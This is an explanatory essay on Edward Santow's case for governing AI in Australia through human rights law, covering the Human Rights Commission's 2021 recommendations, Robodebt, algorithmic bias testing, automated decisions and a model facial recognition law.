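# Edward Santow on human rights and the governance of AI in Australia

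## Who is Edward Santow, and why does he want human rights law to govern AI?

Edward Santow is an Australian human rights lawyer who works on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). He was Australia's Human Rights Commissioner from 2016 to 2021 and now co-directs the Human Technology Institute (HTI), a research and policy group at the University of Technology Sydney. As Commissioner, he led the first major Australian inquiry into how new technology affects human rights. Since then he has argued fairly consistently that governments should regulate AI through enforceable law grounded in human rights, because the voluntary ethics principles that companies and governments have relied on are not enough.

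He came to the subject from public law. He had worked as a solicitor in private practice, a research director at the Gilbert + Tobin Centre of Public Law and a senior lecturer at the University of New South Wales, according to *Ed Santow*, a speaker's biography from UN Global Compact Network Australia. iTnews' *Outgoing human rights commissioner takes UTS AI ethics gig* reports that he then ran the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, a human rights not-for-profit, for almost six years before becoming Commissioner in July 2016. His work as Commissioner also covered refugees, national security and the rights of LGBTIQ+ people. After leaving in 2021, he founded HTI with Nicholas Davis and Sally Cripps. The University of Technology Sydney announced in February 2024 that he had joined the Australian Government's AI Expert Group, so he has both advised the Government on AI reform and criticised its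 pace.

### The police list

Santow had no background in technology when he first encountered an algorithm. He tells the story at most length in *Still on a learning curve*, an undated interview for QLS Proctor, a Queensland lawyers' magazine. The Advocacy Centre gave free legal help to young people who had had bad encounters with the police. He recalls that all of these clients had dark skin, some were only 12, and few were accused of anything serious. The police eventually disclosed that they kept a list called the Suspect Target Management Plan. Then a New South Wales minister admitted in parliament that "an algorithm or AI-based system" was searching the criminal justice database for young people who might go on to a life of crime. Officers repeatedly checked on those people, on the theory that the attention would steer them away from crime.

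Santow thinks the theory was bad on its own terms, because constant police checks do not teach a teenager to trust the police. Mukherjee, writing up a podcast interview with him, reports that the tool also disproportionately flagged Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander youths, in a state where they make up less than three per cent of the population.

These are recollections from about a decade later, and they differ a little (in Mukherjee's version, almost all the clients had dark skin). They are weak evidence about that particular tool because they don't explain how the algorithm scored anyone or how much it added to what officers would have done anyway. Santow concluded from the episode that a list can do harm on a larger scale than one prejudiced officer, who can stop only the people he meets, because it can send every patrol to the same children.

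### The Commission's inquiry

The Australian Human Rights Commission (the Commission) is an independent statutory body that promotes and protects human rights. It can recommend changes to the law, but the Government can ignore them. Australia has signed seven core human rights treaties, yet it has no national human rights act. The treaties bind Australia internationally, but a person can generally rely on one in an Australian court only where Parliament has written it into a statute. Parliament has done that piecemeal, through laws such as the Disability Discrimination Act 1992, so someone treated badly by a federal computer system has to find a particular statute that covers the case. Much of what Santow has proposed since is an attempt to work within that limit.

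The Commission's Human Rights and Technology Project ran for about three years. It opened its consultation with an issues paper in 2018. A white paper in 2019 suggested a new organisation to lead on AI, and a discussion paper that December put draft proposals out for comment. The project ended with the *Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021), which is dated March 2021 and makes 38 recommendations. Santow is one of its six named authors, but its views are formally the Commission's.

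The project covered AI in decisions about people and access to digital communication technology for people with disability. It left out other subjects that the Commission also considered pressing, including social media's effect on democracy, lethal autonomous weapons and the future of work. The evidence came from roundtables, written submissions and interviews with experts. Santow told QLS Proctor that people said repeatedly during the consultation that they had just realised their personal information could be used against them. Four partners supplied expertise and some of the resources: the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, the legal publisher LexisNexis and the University of Technology Sydney. LexisNexis later published Santow's book, and the university later employed him.

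Between the discussion paper and the Final Report, Santow (2020) published *Emerging from AI utopia*, an editorial in *Science*, on 3 April 2020. He wrote that the picture of AI as an improvement to every part of life was starting to crack as people saw AI used to "surveil, discriminate, and cause other harms". He then asked which existing legal frameworks could protect people, and much of his later argument rests on this focus on existing law.

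### The case for law

Santow gives part of his case for using human rights law, rather than product safety or consumer protection law, in *Machines in Our Image: The Need for Human Rights in the Age of AI*. He wrote the book with Daniel Nellor, a Melbourne author and playwright with a doctorate in philosophy. Doraisamy (2024) reported its publication that November in *New book explores essential human considerations in age of AI*. Santow and Nellor explain their core argument in LexisNexis' *Q&A with Authors Edward Santow and Daniel Nellor*. AI has no data from the future, so it bases its predictions on historical data, which ties people to the past. Old problems such as discrimination can then return in new forms. If that is the characteristic harm of AI, human rights law is a natural place to look for a remedy because it already deals with discrimination.

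To a lawyer, a human right is a standard that states have negotiated, written down and agreed to follow. Farthing and colleagues conclude that Australia already owes these duties whatever technology it uses, and that because other countries have accepted the same standards, they offer a ready-made basis for international cooperation. Germany's national AI strategy, for instance, requires AI to respect fundamental rights and the federal government to close gaps in protection. The Final Report is on weaker ground when it describes companies as obliged to respect human rights under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Those principles are not a treaty and no court can enforce them directly, so any binding duty on companies has to come from domestic statutes.

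Santow contrasts human rights law with ethics principles, which are published commitments to fairness, transparency and the like that an organisation adopts by choice. If a bank's software turns down a home loan, then under a commitment to "fairness" the bank decides what fairness means, and the applicant has nobody to complain to. Discrimination law specifies the grounds on which the bank may not refuse and provides a complaints process. This is what Farthing and colleagues mean when they say that ethical frameworks can complement enforceable rights but "cannot replace them".

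HTI put the point more bluntly two years later, in a submission to the Government's review of AI regulation. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, Davis, Farthing and Santow (2023) argued that government and industry had relied too much on ethical guidance and other self-regulation, with little effect on behaviour. They state this more confidently than their evidence warrants. Their footnote for the limited effect leads back to the Final Report, which Farthing and Santow also co-wrote. They add HTI's own research with corporate leaders, most of whom said they lacked the skills and frameworks to govern AI, and Luke Munn's academic article "The uselessness of AI ethics". These sources give the claim some support, but none of them compares firms that adopted principles with firms that did not. The argument from the loan applicant's position doesn't need such a comparison, because a promise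 that nobody enforces gives the applicant no remedy, however sincerely the bank made it.

Santow supports some voluntary measures, but he objects to vague ones and to relying on voluntary measures alone. His best-known line on the subject, that industry wanted "no more fluffy principles", comes from Mukherjee's article, where Santow was explaining the appeal of a voluntary AI safety standard he had helped write. The 2023 submission also recommends a mix of binding law and softer measures.

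Santow argues that existing law already applies to AI. In an article of 14 August 2023, which the University of Technology Sydney republished, Santow, Davis and Farthing looked at why technology companies had begun to ask for regulation. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had told the US Congress that May that regulating AI was essential. The three accepted that the change of heart might be genuine, but they thought such appeals assumed that no law applied to AI yet, which they called "plain wrong". For example, an adviser who recommends health insurance may not take secret commissions or give negligent advice, whether the advice comes from an abacus or the most sophisticated AI. Santow and Nellor told LexisNexis that a rule nobody enforces is "just a good idea", and Santow, Davis and Farthing saw a significant part of the problem in the failure of regulators, courts and lawyers to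 enforce the law consistently when AI is involved.

New legislation comes last in this argument, to fill specific gaps. Davis and colleagues want the Government first to find where existing law falls short, starting with the uses of AI that carry the most serious risk of harm. They also want new rules to address how AI is used rather than the technology itself. A company might use AI to predict what customers will like about a type of product, and a judge deciding on bail might use it to predict whether an accused person will reoffend. A law written about prediction software would treat these uses alike, even though a bad prediction means poor sales for the company and can mean jail for the accused person. The duties should therefore fall on the people and organisations responsible for the system's outputs, including those who chose the problem, paid for the tool and decided how staff would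 use it.

The submission treats "regulate uses, not technologies" as a default with exceptions. It accepts technology-specific law where neutral law would fail to address a risk. The main example is facial recognition, for which HTI has drafted a model law. The submission also calls for a framework AI Act, so a reader could fairly wonder how much of the default is left. On the most charitable reading, the default still requires anyone who wants a special law for a technology to show first what the general law misses.

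### Are rights any clearer than ethics, and can law keep up?

One objection is that Santow's criticism of ethics frameworks also applies to human rights, because "privacy" and "equality" are broad words, people disagree about what they require, and rights collide. In the Final Report, Farthing and colleagues concede some of this. They write of "sometimes complex inter-relationships" between rights and acknowledge that the application of human rights law to new technology is still developing. Their example, the facial recognition case that South Wales Police lost in August 2020, shows how a court can apply a broad word to specific facts. Everyone in the case could agree that privacy mattered, but the court still had to decide whether these police had respected it when using this system, and its ruling bound them. No ethics framework has a comparable step. However, the British court was applying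 a national human rights act, which Australia does not have, so the example supports Santow's general theory more than his case for Australia under current law.

The Final Report comes closest to a direct reply when it turns rights into procedures for testing a system before it is used, giving reasons to the person it affects, and letting that person challenge the result. People who disagree about how far privacy extends may still agree that someone who loses a benefit should be told why. These procedures narrow the dispute but don't end it, because whoever hears the challenge still needs a standard to judge it by.

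The other objection is that parliaments move too slowly to keep up with AI. Santow has a better answer to this one, which follows from the claim about existing law. If the ban on negligent advice already covers a chatbot, nobody has to wait for a new statute, and a rule that does not mention any technology does not go out of date when the technology changes. Davis and colleagues add that unclear law encourages harmful innovation and discourages the responsible kind. They also make an economic case. In the survey they cite, only 34 per cent of Australians were willing to trust AI systems, and Davis and colleagues expect good regulation to raise that figure and help the technology spread. The link between regulation and trust is their inference, but a reasonable one, because the same research found that Australians preferred government regulation to self-regulation by industry.

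But his answer depends on regulators having the money and expertise to act, which he says they lack. The August 2023 article criticised "extreme policy lethargy" in Australia and noted that the Government had yet to commit to modernising privacy law. Enforcing existing law can be quicker than passing new law, but not if regulators have to wait for the government to provide the money and expertise they need.

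### Generative AI, elections and existential risk

The Final Report came out before ChatGPT and similar systems that generate text and images. Santow has since treated generative AI as a mixed blessing. In November 2024 Doraisamy quoted him saying that AI was "helping to democratise information and even insights". He explained to QLS Proctor that most people with a legal question cannot afford a lawyer and legal aid cannot reach them all, so a free application that tells them something is worth having, even though it makes errors.

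In the same interview, he warned lawyers that developers have optimised these systems to be fluent rather than accurate, and that long runs of correct answers lull users into trusting the one that is wildly wrong. A source that was always unreliable would be safer, because people would check it. Junior lawyers are the most exposed, since they do not yet know enough to notice a mistake. Developers had also gathered copyright material from the open web, and he considered it an open question whether the resulting applications were lawful. To get a useful answer, a lawyer also has to type in details of the client's case, which may be privileged. He called the technology "super experimental" and not ready to replace a lawyer. That judgment was about the tools of the time, which have improved a great deal since, but the questions about copyright and privilege do not depend on how good the tools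 are.

Santow's recorded evidence on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people, is narrower than some accounts of it. South Korea banned deepfakes in election campaigning for the 90 days before its general election of 10 April 2024, and local reports counted 388 violations found and taken down. Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on democracy*, a chapter of a Senate committee's 2024 interim report, records Santow's explanation that the scheme worked as it did because South Korea had changed the law, had given the regulator the resources to enforce it, and could work closely enough with social media companies to get material down fast. Two of these three reasons concern enforcement, which is consistent with the rest of his argument.

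*Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* lists Santow among the supporters of the South Korean approach and calls for a ban on generative AI in election material before the next federal election. Santow described the South Korean ban, but the committee's chapter does not record him endorsing it, and the paragraph that Pocock cites is about a different organisation, Reset.Tech. In the same chapter, Lorraine Finlay, who succeeded Santow as Human Rights Commissioner, accepted that AI disinformation could harm human rights and democratic processes, but warned that laws against it must also protect freedom of expression. The committee declined to recommend a ban, as InnovationAus' *Inquiry stops short of election ban on AI deepfakes* reported. New South Wales has since made its own laws, which NSW Parliament's *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW* examines. The Human Technology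 Institute's *Our recent policy submissions* includes a submission to a parliamentary inquiry into social media on how journalism and public interest media can help counter misinformation. The submission gives the institute's position, and the list does not name Santow as an author.

Santow appears to have taken no public position on existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. He writes about harms that have already happened or are under way. In his foreword to the Final Report, he refers to "dystopian threats", but his examples are mass surveillance and the unaccountable exercise of power by governments and corporations. When LexisNexis asked him and Nellor for the most dystopian recent effect of AI, they chose Robodebt, the Australian Government's automated scheme that issued incorrect welfare debt notices to hundreds of thousands of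 people, and pointed out that its algorithm was very simple. He could have given that answer whether he worries about extinction, thinks the worry is a distraction, or holds neither view.

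## What do governments and companies owe people when AI helps decide about them?

Santow often returns to Robodebt, a scheme the Australian Government launched in 2016 to recover welfare overpayments. The arithmetic behind it was simple enough to do by hand. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* explains that Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, took a person's yearly income from the tax office and averaged it into fortnights. Centrelink then compared the result with what the person had reported. According to Farthing and colleagues, the system treated any discrepancy as evidence of undeclared income and automatically sent out a debt notice.

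Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully reporting no income. Her earnings of A$26,000 for the year average A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, or A$13,000 altogether. Centrelink recalculates her benefits using the average and bills her for the difference, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her earnings while she worked, but she claimed no benefits then, so the two errors don't cancel out. The method is reliable only for people with steady pay, which many people who move on and off benefits don't have.

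In May 2020 the Government announced that it would refund A$721 million to 373,000 people for 470,000 debts. That November it agreed to pay another A$112 million in compensation to settle a class action, and to stop pursuing A$398 million in wrongly raised debts. Even before the refunds, the scheme had brought in little more than it cost. It recovered A$785 million between 2016 and 2019 and cost A$606 million, according to official figures in the University of Adelaide's *A failure of artificial intelligence* (2021). Writing on their university's website (UTS, 2026), Santow and Sarah Sacher, a colleague at HTI, estimate that the scheme affected half a million people and that addressing the injustice cost taxpayers about A$2 billion.

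### Does Robodebt tell us anything about AI?

Anton van den Hengel, who directs the Centre for Augmented Reasoning in Adelaide, thinks people unfairly blame AI for Robodebt. *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures* (Bushell-Embling, 2023) quotes him saying that the scheme used no AI, "just ordinary human decision-making applied at scale". Robodebt falls within Farthing and colleagues' subject only because they count automation as a form of AI.

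In an interview reported in Brookes's *Robodebt was technology ‘beta testing’ on most vulnerable citizens*, Santow compared Robodebt to releasing unfinished software and letting the users find the faults. The Government had not properly accounted for accuracy, accountability and fairness, and he warned that Australia's lack of strategic AI skills could lead to more such disasters. His argument is about how governments adopt technology, so it doesn't matter much whether Robodebt used AI. An agency that cannot safely introduce income averaging is unlikely to do better with a system that its own staff struggle to understand.

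This seems right, but Robodebt is poor evidence about the problems peculiar to machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from data. Machine learning systems can be opaque even to experts, whereas anyone who knew how Robodebt worked could have found the flaw with a hand calculation. The scheme is therefore a useful test of some of the duties the Commission proposed, but irrelevant to others.

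### What government would owe

Recommendations 2 to 8 of the Final Report deal with administrative decisions, which are decisions officials make about a particular person under a law, such as whether to grant her a visa or a benefit. The recommended duties apply to AI-informed decision making, the report's term for using AI in decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

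As a first duty, legislation would require an agency to complete a human rights impact assessment before using a system. The assessment would study how the system may affect people's rights and include public consultation focused on those it is most likely to affect. The agency would have to assess whether the system complies with Australia's human rights treaties, whether it automates any discretion, whether humans can review its decisions, and whether legislation authorises it. Farthing and colleagues cite a February 2020 case in which a Dutch court found that an automated tool for detecting welfare fraud breached the right to private and family life. The Dutch government had used the tool mostly in areas with many poor and vulnerable people and refused to disclose which indicators it relied on.

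The question about legislation is central to Robodebt, because the Government conceded in court in 2019 that averaged income alone could not lawfully establish a debt. But an assessment may not have stopped the scheme. The Royal Commission that later investigated it found that officials went ahead despite internal legal advice in 2014 that the plan would need new legislation. An agency willing to ignore its own lawyers could also write a favourable assessment of its own plan. Public consultation is probably the more valuable part of the proposal, since welfare recipients and their advocates could have explained how averaging affects people with irregular work. A few submissions to the Human Rights Commission objected that consultation would take too much time and money, but that objection seems weaker given how much the refunds cost.

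Once a system is running, the agency would have to tell people when AI had materially contributed to a decision about them and how to challenge that decision. Some submissions warned of "notice fatigue" if the notices contained little useful information. The public knew so little about the Government's use of AI in such decisions that the Commission also wanted an independent audit of all current and proposed uses, with published results.

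The duty to explain is the most demanding. Under Recommendation 5, the Government should not make an administrative decision if it cannot generate reasons or a technical explanation for the person affected. Recommendation 6 would amend the Acts Interpretation Act 1901 so that an existing right to reasons also covers automated decisions. A person with that right could also request a technical explanation in a form that an expert could check. Someone who lost a benefit, for example, could use the ordinary reasons to understand why and decide whether to appeal. An expert could use the technical explanation to verify that those were the real reasons.

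Several organisations, including Amazon Web Services and Telstra, opposed an earlier version of the ban on unexplainable decisions, and some argued that it would inhibit innovation. Farthing and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to generate reasons for some forms of AI, but conclude that this is a reason for government not to use them. The Constitution guarantees that courts can review the lawfulness of federal officials' decisions. Citing an article by Santow and the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, Farthing and colleagues add that a wholly opaque decision might be unconstitutional if it prevents this review. However, they leave the content of a technical explanation to later guidance. Some techniques only approximate an opaque model with a simpler one, and the ban would be much weaker if such an approximation satisfied it.

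The Commission's reform would generally give anyone affected by an AI-informed administrative decision a right to merits review, in which a tribunal considers the decision afresh and can replace it with a better one. Many decisions already carry this right, so the reform would only fill gaps. The Commission allowed for rare exceptions, such as national security.

A 2018 tax case in the Full Federal Court, *Pintarich*, illustrates the need for clear rights of review. A tax official had used a computer program to generate a letter about a man's tax debt. The majority held that the letter was not a reviewable "decision", because a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal meaning of "decision" has to keep up with how agencies actually make decisions. If the majority's reasoning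 applies widely, an agency that automates a process could inadvertently leave no decision for a court to review.

A right to merits review would have added little in Robodebt, because welfare recipients could already appeal to a tribunal. When a tribunal cancels one person's debt, it does not stop the program that produced the debt, and most people who receive a bill from the government don't appeal.

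### Why companies would owe less

Recommendations 9 to 13, which cover companies, are noticeably less demanding. A company would have to notify people when it materially used AI in a decision affecting their legal or similarly significant rights, but it would not have to do an impact assessment. The Government would only encourage one through its voluntary AI Ethics Principles. This choice is slightly awkward because the report also finds that ethical frameworks are no substitute for enforceable rights. Farthing and colleagues say they had not found a compelling case for making the assessments compulsory for companies, and they leave the question open.

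Companies would also have no new general duty to give reasons. This follows from the principle that using AI should not change the legal rules for a decision. Australian law usually entitles people to reasons from government and only exceptionally from companies, so applying the existing rules to AI keeps that difference. Businesses added in their submissions that explanations would be expensive and could reveal trade secrets or other people's personal information.

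The Commission also rejected a general right to have a human review a company's decision. Its reasons, quoted by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, were that people can already challenge unlawful discrimination by companies in courts and tribunals, that no single form of review would suit every use of AI, and that humans cannot currently make some of these decisions more accurately without AI's help. These are sensible objections to one rule for the whole economy, but they are less convincing against a narrower rule for home loans or jobs, which would be easier to write. Farthing and colleagues accept that there may be a case for new rights to reasons in particular areas.

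Two proposals would make existing rights easier to enforce. Under Recommendation 13, a company could not refuse a court's or regulator's order to produce information on the ground that its technology made compliance difficult. If it failed to comply for that reason, the court could draw an adverse inference. For example, a woman might sue a bank for sex discrimination after it refuses her a loan, and the court might order the bank to show how its software reached the result. If the bank replies that nobody can tell, the court may count that against it. Without this rule, a company could benefit in court from choosing a system that nobody can examine. But the rule only helps someone who has already brought a case or interested a regulator, and an applicant who gets no reasons may never suspect that she has a case.

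Under the other proposal, a rebuttable presumption of liability, a court would assume that the company responsible for a decision was legally liable for it unless there were strong legal reasons to conclude otherwise. Gilbert + Tobin called this probably the most interesting of the recommendations and one of the more innovative by global standards. But several parties may contribute to a decision. A bank might, for example, buy software from a developer who trained it on a data broker's records, and then adjust it. The firm complains that the Final Report calls for liability to be divided fairly between such parties without addressing how that would work in law or in practice.

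The criticism is fair, although the sentence the firm quotes comes from a summary of submissions. The Commission itself answers that existing laws on negligence, product liability and discrimination already divide responsibility, and that the presumption would resolve their ambiguities. This may be enough for the rejected applicant, since she can sue the bank and leave it to recover the money from the developer. It is much less help to a small company deciding whether to buy a large developer's product, especially if the contract makes the buyer bear all the risk.

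### Finding and fixing algorithmic bias

Notices and reasons go to one person at a time, so they can easily fail to reveal algorithmic bias, meaning outputs of a decision system that result in unfairness or discrimination, often because of statistical bias. A woman refused by an electricity company cannot see that it refuses women more often than men unless somebody compares the two groups.

In November 2020, the Commission published a technical paper on how to do this, which *New tools for Fairer AI* (2020), from the national science agency CSIRO, described as the first of its kind in Australia. Santow co-wrote the technical paper with six others. The Gradient Institute, a non-profit that researches ethical AI, led the technical work. The other partners were the Consumer Policy Research Centre, the consumer group CHOICE, and CSIRO's digital arm, Data61.

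Lattimore, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2020), in *Using artificial intelligence to make decisions*, simulated an electricity company that uses AI to choose which applicants to offer a competitively priced contract. They generated records for fictitious customers, usually 10,000 of them, with details such as income and whether each customer had been profitable. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, multiplies each of a new applicant's details by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the applicant will be profitable. The company makes an offer if the probability is above a threshold.

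The paper uses three measures of fairness. Selection parity compares the share of each group that gets an offer. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison, but only among applicants who would be profitable. Precision parity looks at the people in each group who got offers and compares the share who turn out to be profitable. A system can do well on one measure and badly on another.

Lattimore and colleagues then built a different source of bias into each of five scenarios and tried to correct it. The table gives the share of correct predictions before and after the correction.

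| Source of bias | Disadvantaged group | Correction | Accuracy for that group | Accuracy for the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real inequality in incomes | Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people | Lower their threshold for an offer | 0.87 to 0.79 | 0.91 to 0.91 |
| Outdated data | Women | Retrain on current data | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.93 to 0.93 |
| Prejudice in the records | South-east Asian Australians | Remove the bias from the labels | 0.93 to 0.94 | 0.94 to 0.94 |
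| Too little data on the group | People under 25 | Add 900 records | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.94 to 0.95 |
| No information about age | People under 25 | Put age back into the data | 0.91 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.86 |

In four of the five scenarios, the correction made the system more accurate for the disadvantaged group. The bias in those four came from bad data or a model that lacked relevant information, so the company was also losing good customers. In the second scenario, the system selected 13 per cent fewer of the profitable women than of the profitable men. Deleting sex from the data helped only partly, because the model began marking down people whose browsing history resembled women's. In the last scenario, leaving out age caused the problem. A company that deletes sensitive details could therefore leave some discrimination in place or even create it.

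The first scenario is harder because the data is accurate. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people have lower incomes on average, the simulation makes income affect profitability, and the model reflects the resulting difference. Lowering the threshold evens out the offers, but wrong predictions about this group rise from 13 to 21 in every 100 because the company accepts more people who turn out not to be profitable. It would probably have to cancel some of their debts. Lattimore and colleagues think the original system could breach the Racial Discrimination Act despite its accuracy. Whether an electricity company should pay to offset inequality it did not cause is a political question.

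The other corrections have drawbacks too. Using more data is more expensive and reduces privacy. A more complex model may be fairer but harder to interpret, which makes the duty to explain harder to meet.

The simulation shows that these biases can arise, but it doesn't measure how common they are in real companies. The researchers also knew about the bias because they had introduced it themselves, an advantage no company has. In the third scenario, prejudiced staff refuse payment extensions to south-east Asian customers, who then have more late payments on record. Two of the three fairness measures barely detect the problem because they check the predictions against the same tainted records. The third measure finds a gap in offers, but real inequality would also produce one. A company would have to investigate how its records came about before it knew which correction to use.

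### Automated decisions since the Final Report

Reformers have since tended to use the broader term "automated decision-making", which covers any computer system, simple or complex, that makes or helps make a decision. Using this term avoids the argument over whether Robodebt was AI. The Human Technology Institute (HTI) used it in a submission to the Attorney-General's Department's consultation on the Government's own systems. HTI describes the submission as proposing changes to law and policy so that these systems are effective, lawful and accountable.

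In 2024, Parliament amended the Privacy Act to require a limited form of notice, due to start on 10 December 2026. The requirement applies where a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or to do something substantially and directly related to making that decision. Federal agencies, and companies that the Act covers, will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information these programs use and what kinds of decisions they are involved in.

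This falls well short of the Commission's proposal. A statement in a bank's privacy policy that it uses software to assess loans doesn't tell an applicant that software helped to reject her application, and it gives her no new right to reasons or review. HTI had welcomed the bill as a first step but said much more was needed.

In 2026 the Government proposed to automate decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disability. Santow and Sacher called the automation provisions a "Trojan horse" in a bill that was mainly about containing the scheme's cost. In an article for UTS, published on 15 June during parliamentary debate, they said the bill would let a computer decide a person's support needs and access to funding, even where the decision called for discretion or evaluative judgment. The bill required guidance on automation but didn't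 specify its contents. It also removed the regular internal review of automated decisions by a more senior officer. Instead, the head of the agency that runs the scheme could intervene when they saw fit.

They accepted some automation, noting that a calculator is faster and more reliable than long division. The Government had spoken of automating "low-value, routine claims" with clear criteria, but they objected that the bill allowed far more. They also cited evidence Parliament had heard a week earlier that staff could not change automated decisions made by the tool used to assess older people for aged-care funding, and that this made errors worse. They wanted the bill to say which decisions were safe to automate and to provide effective oversight and review. Their objections concern the bill as it stood in mid-June, so any later amendments could have addressed some of them.

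The case for review is strong, and consistent with what the Commission recommended in 2021. The distinction between discretionary and routine decisions is less convincing, at least as a way of preventing another Robodebt. Averaging a year's income is routine arithmetic, and Robodebt did the arithmetic correctly. Santow and Sacher could reply that deciding whether someone had hidden income was never routine, because an official needed to look at the evidence. But the Government treated it as routine, and a law that allows only routine decisions to be automated still depends on someone recognising which decisions are not routine.

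## How should facial recognition, accessible technology and AI at work be governed?

Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into a set of measurements and compares them with stored measurements. When a phone unlocks for its owner, it compares one face with one record. A police camera can compare every passing face with a long list of wanted people. Davis, Perry and Santow (2022), in *Facial recognition technology*, call the first kind of matching facial verification and the second facial identification. Verification can only confirm or reject an identity that a person has claimed, usually knowingly, while identification can name a stranger without their knowledge.

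In UTS's *Uses & misuses of facial recognition technology*, a recorded webinar, Santow said that as Commissioner he had worried about both misuse and overuse of the technology. The software tends to make more mistakes about women, people with dark skin and people with a physical disability, so they face a greater risk of being mistakenly arrested when police rely on it. But even software that made no mistakes could lead to mass surveillance if enough people used it.

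Even a small error rate in facial recognition produces many wrong results when the system scans a large crowd. About a million travellers pass through Sydney Airport in a week, so Davis and colleagues calculate that an error rate of one per cent would produce 10,000 wrong results. In the American tests they cite, the best algorithms had error rates as low as 0.1 per cent, but the rate could exceed 20 per cent when the same algorithms were given poor images. Those tests are several years old, and the software has probably improved.

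Even a very accurate system can flag more innocent people than guilty ones, because so few of the people it scans are on the watchlist. In the first week of a 2026 trial in Western Australia, police scanned 130,000 people and made 18 arrests, according to SBS News' *'A line has to be drawn'* (2026). If the software had wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, it would have flagged 130 innocent people, or about seven for every arrest. The real rate may have been much lower. Better software would reduce these mistakes, but it wouldn't prevent mass surveillance and might encourage it.

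### From a moratorium to a model law

In 2021 the Commission recommended that the federal, state and territory governments regulate facial recognition and other biometric technology, with express protection for human rights (Recommendation 19). Until they did, it called for a moratorium on using the technology in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and wherever the risk to human rights was high, as in policing (Recommendation 20). The moratorium would still have allowed people to unlock their phones with their faces. It had no deadline, so a government could have left it in place indefinitely by never legislating.

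No moratorium followed. In September 2022, Davis and colleagues published the outline of a law that could have ended a moratorium, had there been one. By then they were fairly unenthusiastic about moratoriums, and called San Francisco's restrictions on its police a "limited and blunt instrument" that can leave many other uses unregulated.

Their model law would apply to anyone who develops or uses facial recognition in Australia, including government agencies and companies. Before using a system, an organisation would rate it on five factors: where it operates, what it does, how well it performs, whether it contributes to significant decisions, and whether people can freely consent. Each rating would be moderate, significant or extreme. The worst rating would determine the presumed overall risk, so a system with four moderate ratings and one extreme rating would be presumed high risk. The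 organisation could rebut the presumption by pointing to its circumstances and safeguards.

The organisation would record all this in a Facial Recognition Impact Assessment. The assessment would state who the system affects, why any limit on their rights is justified, and what the system's known weaknesses are, including differences in accuracy between groups. A regulator would keep the assessments on a public register. Organisations would rate themselves, which is an obvious weakness, but affected people could complain about a rating and the regulator could replace it.

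The duties increase with the risk. Every system would have to comply with a new technical standard and with the Privacy Act, without the exemptions that small businesses and political parties now have. For elevated-risk systems, the organisation would also have to train its staff, provide human review of significant decisions, and accept a duty of care that affected people could enforce. High-risk systems would be illegal except for genuine academic research, uses the regulator had authorised, and police and security work under special rules.

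Under those rules, police could use high-risk systems only to investigate serious crimes, identify the dead or, in limited cases, find missing people. They would need a "face warrant" from a judge or similar independent authority to scan the public live, and the warrant would be limited in time and purpose. A match could never be the sole proof of identity. Davis and colleagues thought the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national privacy regulator, was the obvious body to run the scheme, provided the Government paid for the extra work.

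Aaina Agarwal, an American business and human rights lawyer on Santow's webinar panel, doubted that warrants could make this technology safe. Police can use an exception for terrorism or child abduction only if somebody has already built the surveillance system, and she thought such a system was too dangerous to have at all. The model law partly addresses her objection because it would forbid councils and private owners to connect public CCTV directly to facial recognition. Police with a warrant then couldn't switch on a citywide network. But they would still have the software and the lists, and a later parliament could relax the rules. Davis and colleagues are evidently more willing than Agarwal to trust future governments with that capability.

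### A shop that scans its customers

Suppose a hardware shop scans the face of everyone who walks in and compares it with a list of people banned for theft or violence. The software mistakes an innocent woman for somebody on the list, and a guard turns her away. Under the model law, the system would be rated roughly as follows.

| Factor | In the shop | Likely minimum rating |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Anyone can walk in | Extreme |
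| Function | Compares each face with many others | Significant |
| Performance | Depends on tests under the shop's real conditions | None fixed in advance |
| Decisions | Staff may refuse entry | Significant |
| Consent | A sign at the door, which some customers won't see | Significant |

One extreme rating makes the system presumptively high risk, so the shop would need the regulator's permission before scanning anyone. Davis and colleagues say that shops trying to prevent losses cannot use the police exception. The shop would have to show that it had a legitimate aim and that scanning was a reasonable, necessary and proportionate way to achieve it. In practice, it would need to explain why guards and ordinary cameras weren't enough. Even with permission, it would still have to give the woman a human review.

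The consent rules fit this case badly. Customers could generally refuse a scan and enter some other way, unless facial recognition was the only practical means of deciding whom to admit. Thieves would refuse, so the system would work against them only if the shop could rely on that exception, which would leave honest customers with no real choice either. The model law waives consent in rare circumstances, but the examples Davis and colleagues give are from policing and national security.

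Bunnings, Australia's largest hardware retailer, used facial recognition in 62 stores for a period between 2018 and 2021. In November 2024, the Privacy Commissioner found that Bunnings had breached the Privacy Act. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* lists the reasons, including that signs were unclear and sometimes missing, and that scanning thousands of people to prevent retail crime was disproportionate.

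In early 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal disagreed with the Privacy Commissioner about proportionality. According to OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, the Tribunal accepted that Bunnings had a serious problem with violence and theft by repeat offenders, in large stores that stock potential weapons such as axes and drills. It also gave weight to the company's data security and limited data retention. It let the findings about poor notice and inadequate policies stand. In its first response to the ruling, OAIC said Bunnings should have completed a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment. The Commissioner did not appeal, but warned other retailers not to treat the decision as general approval of facial recognition.

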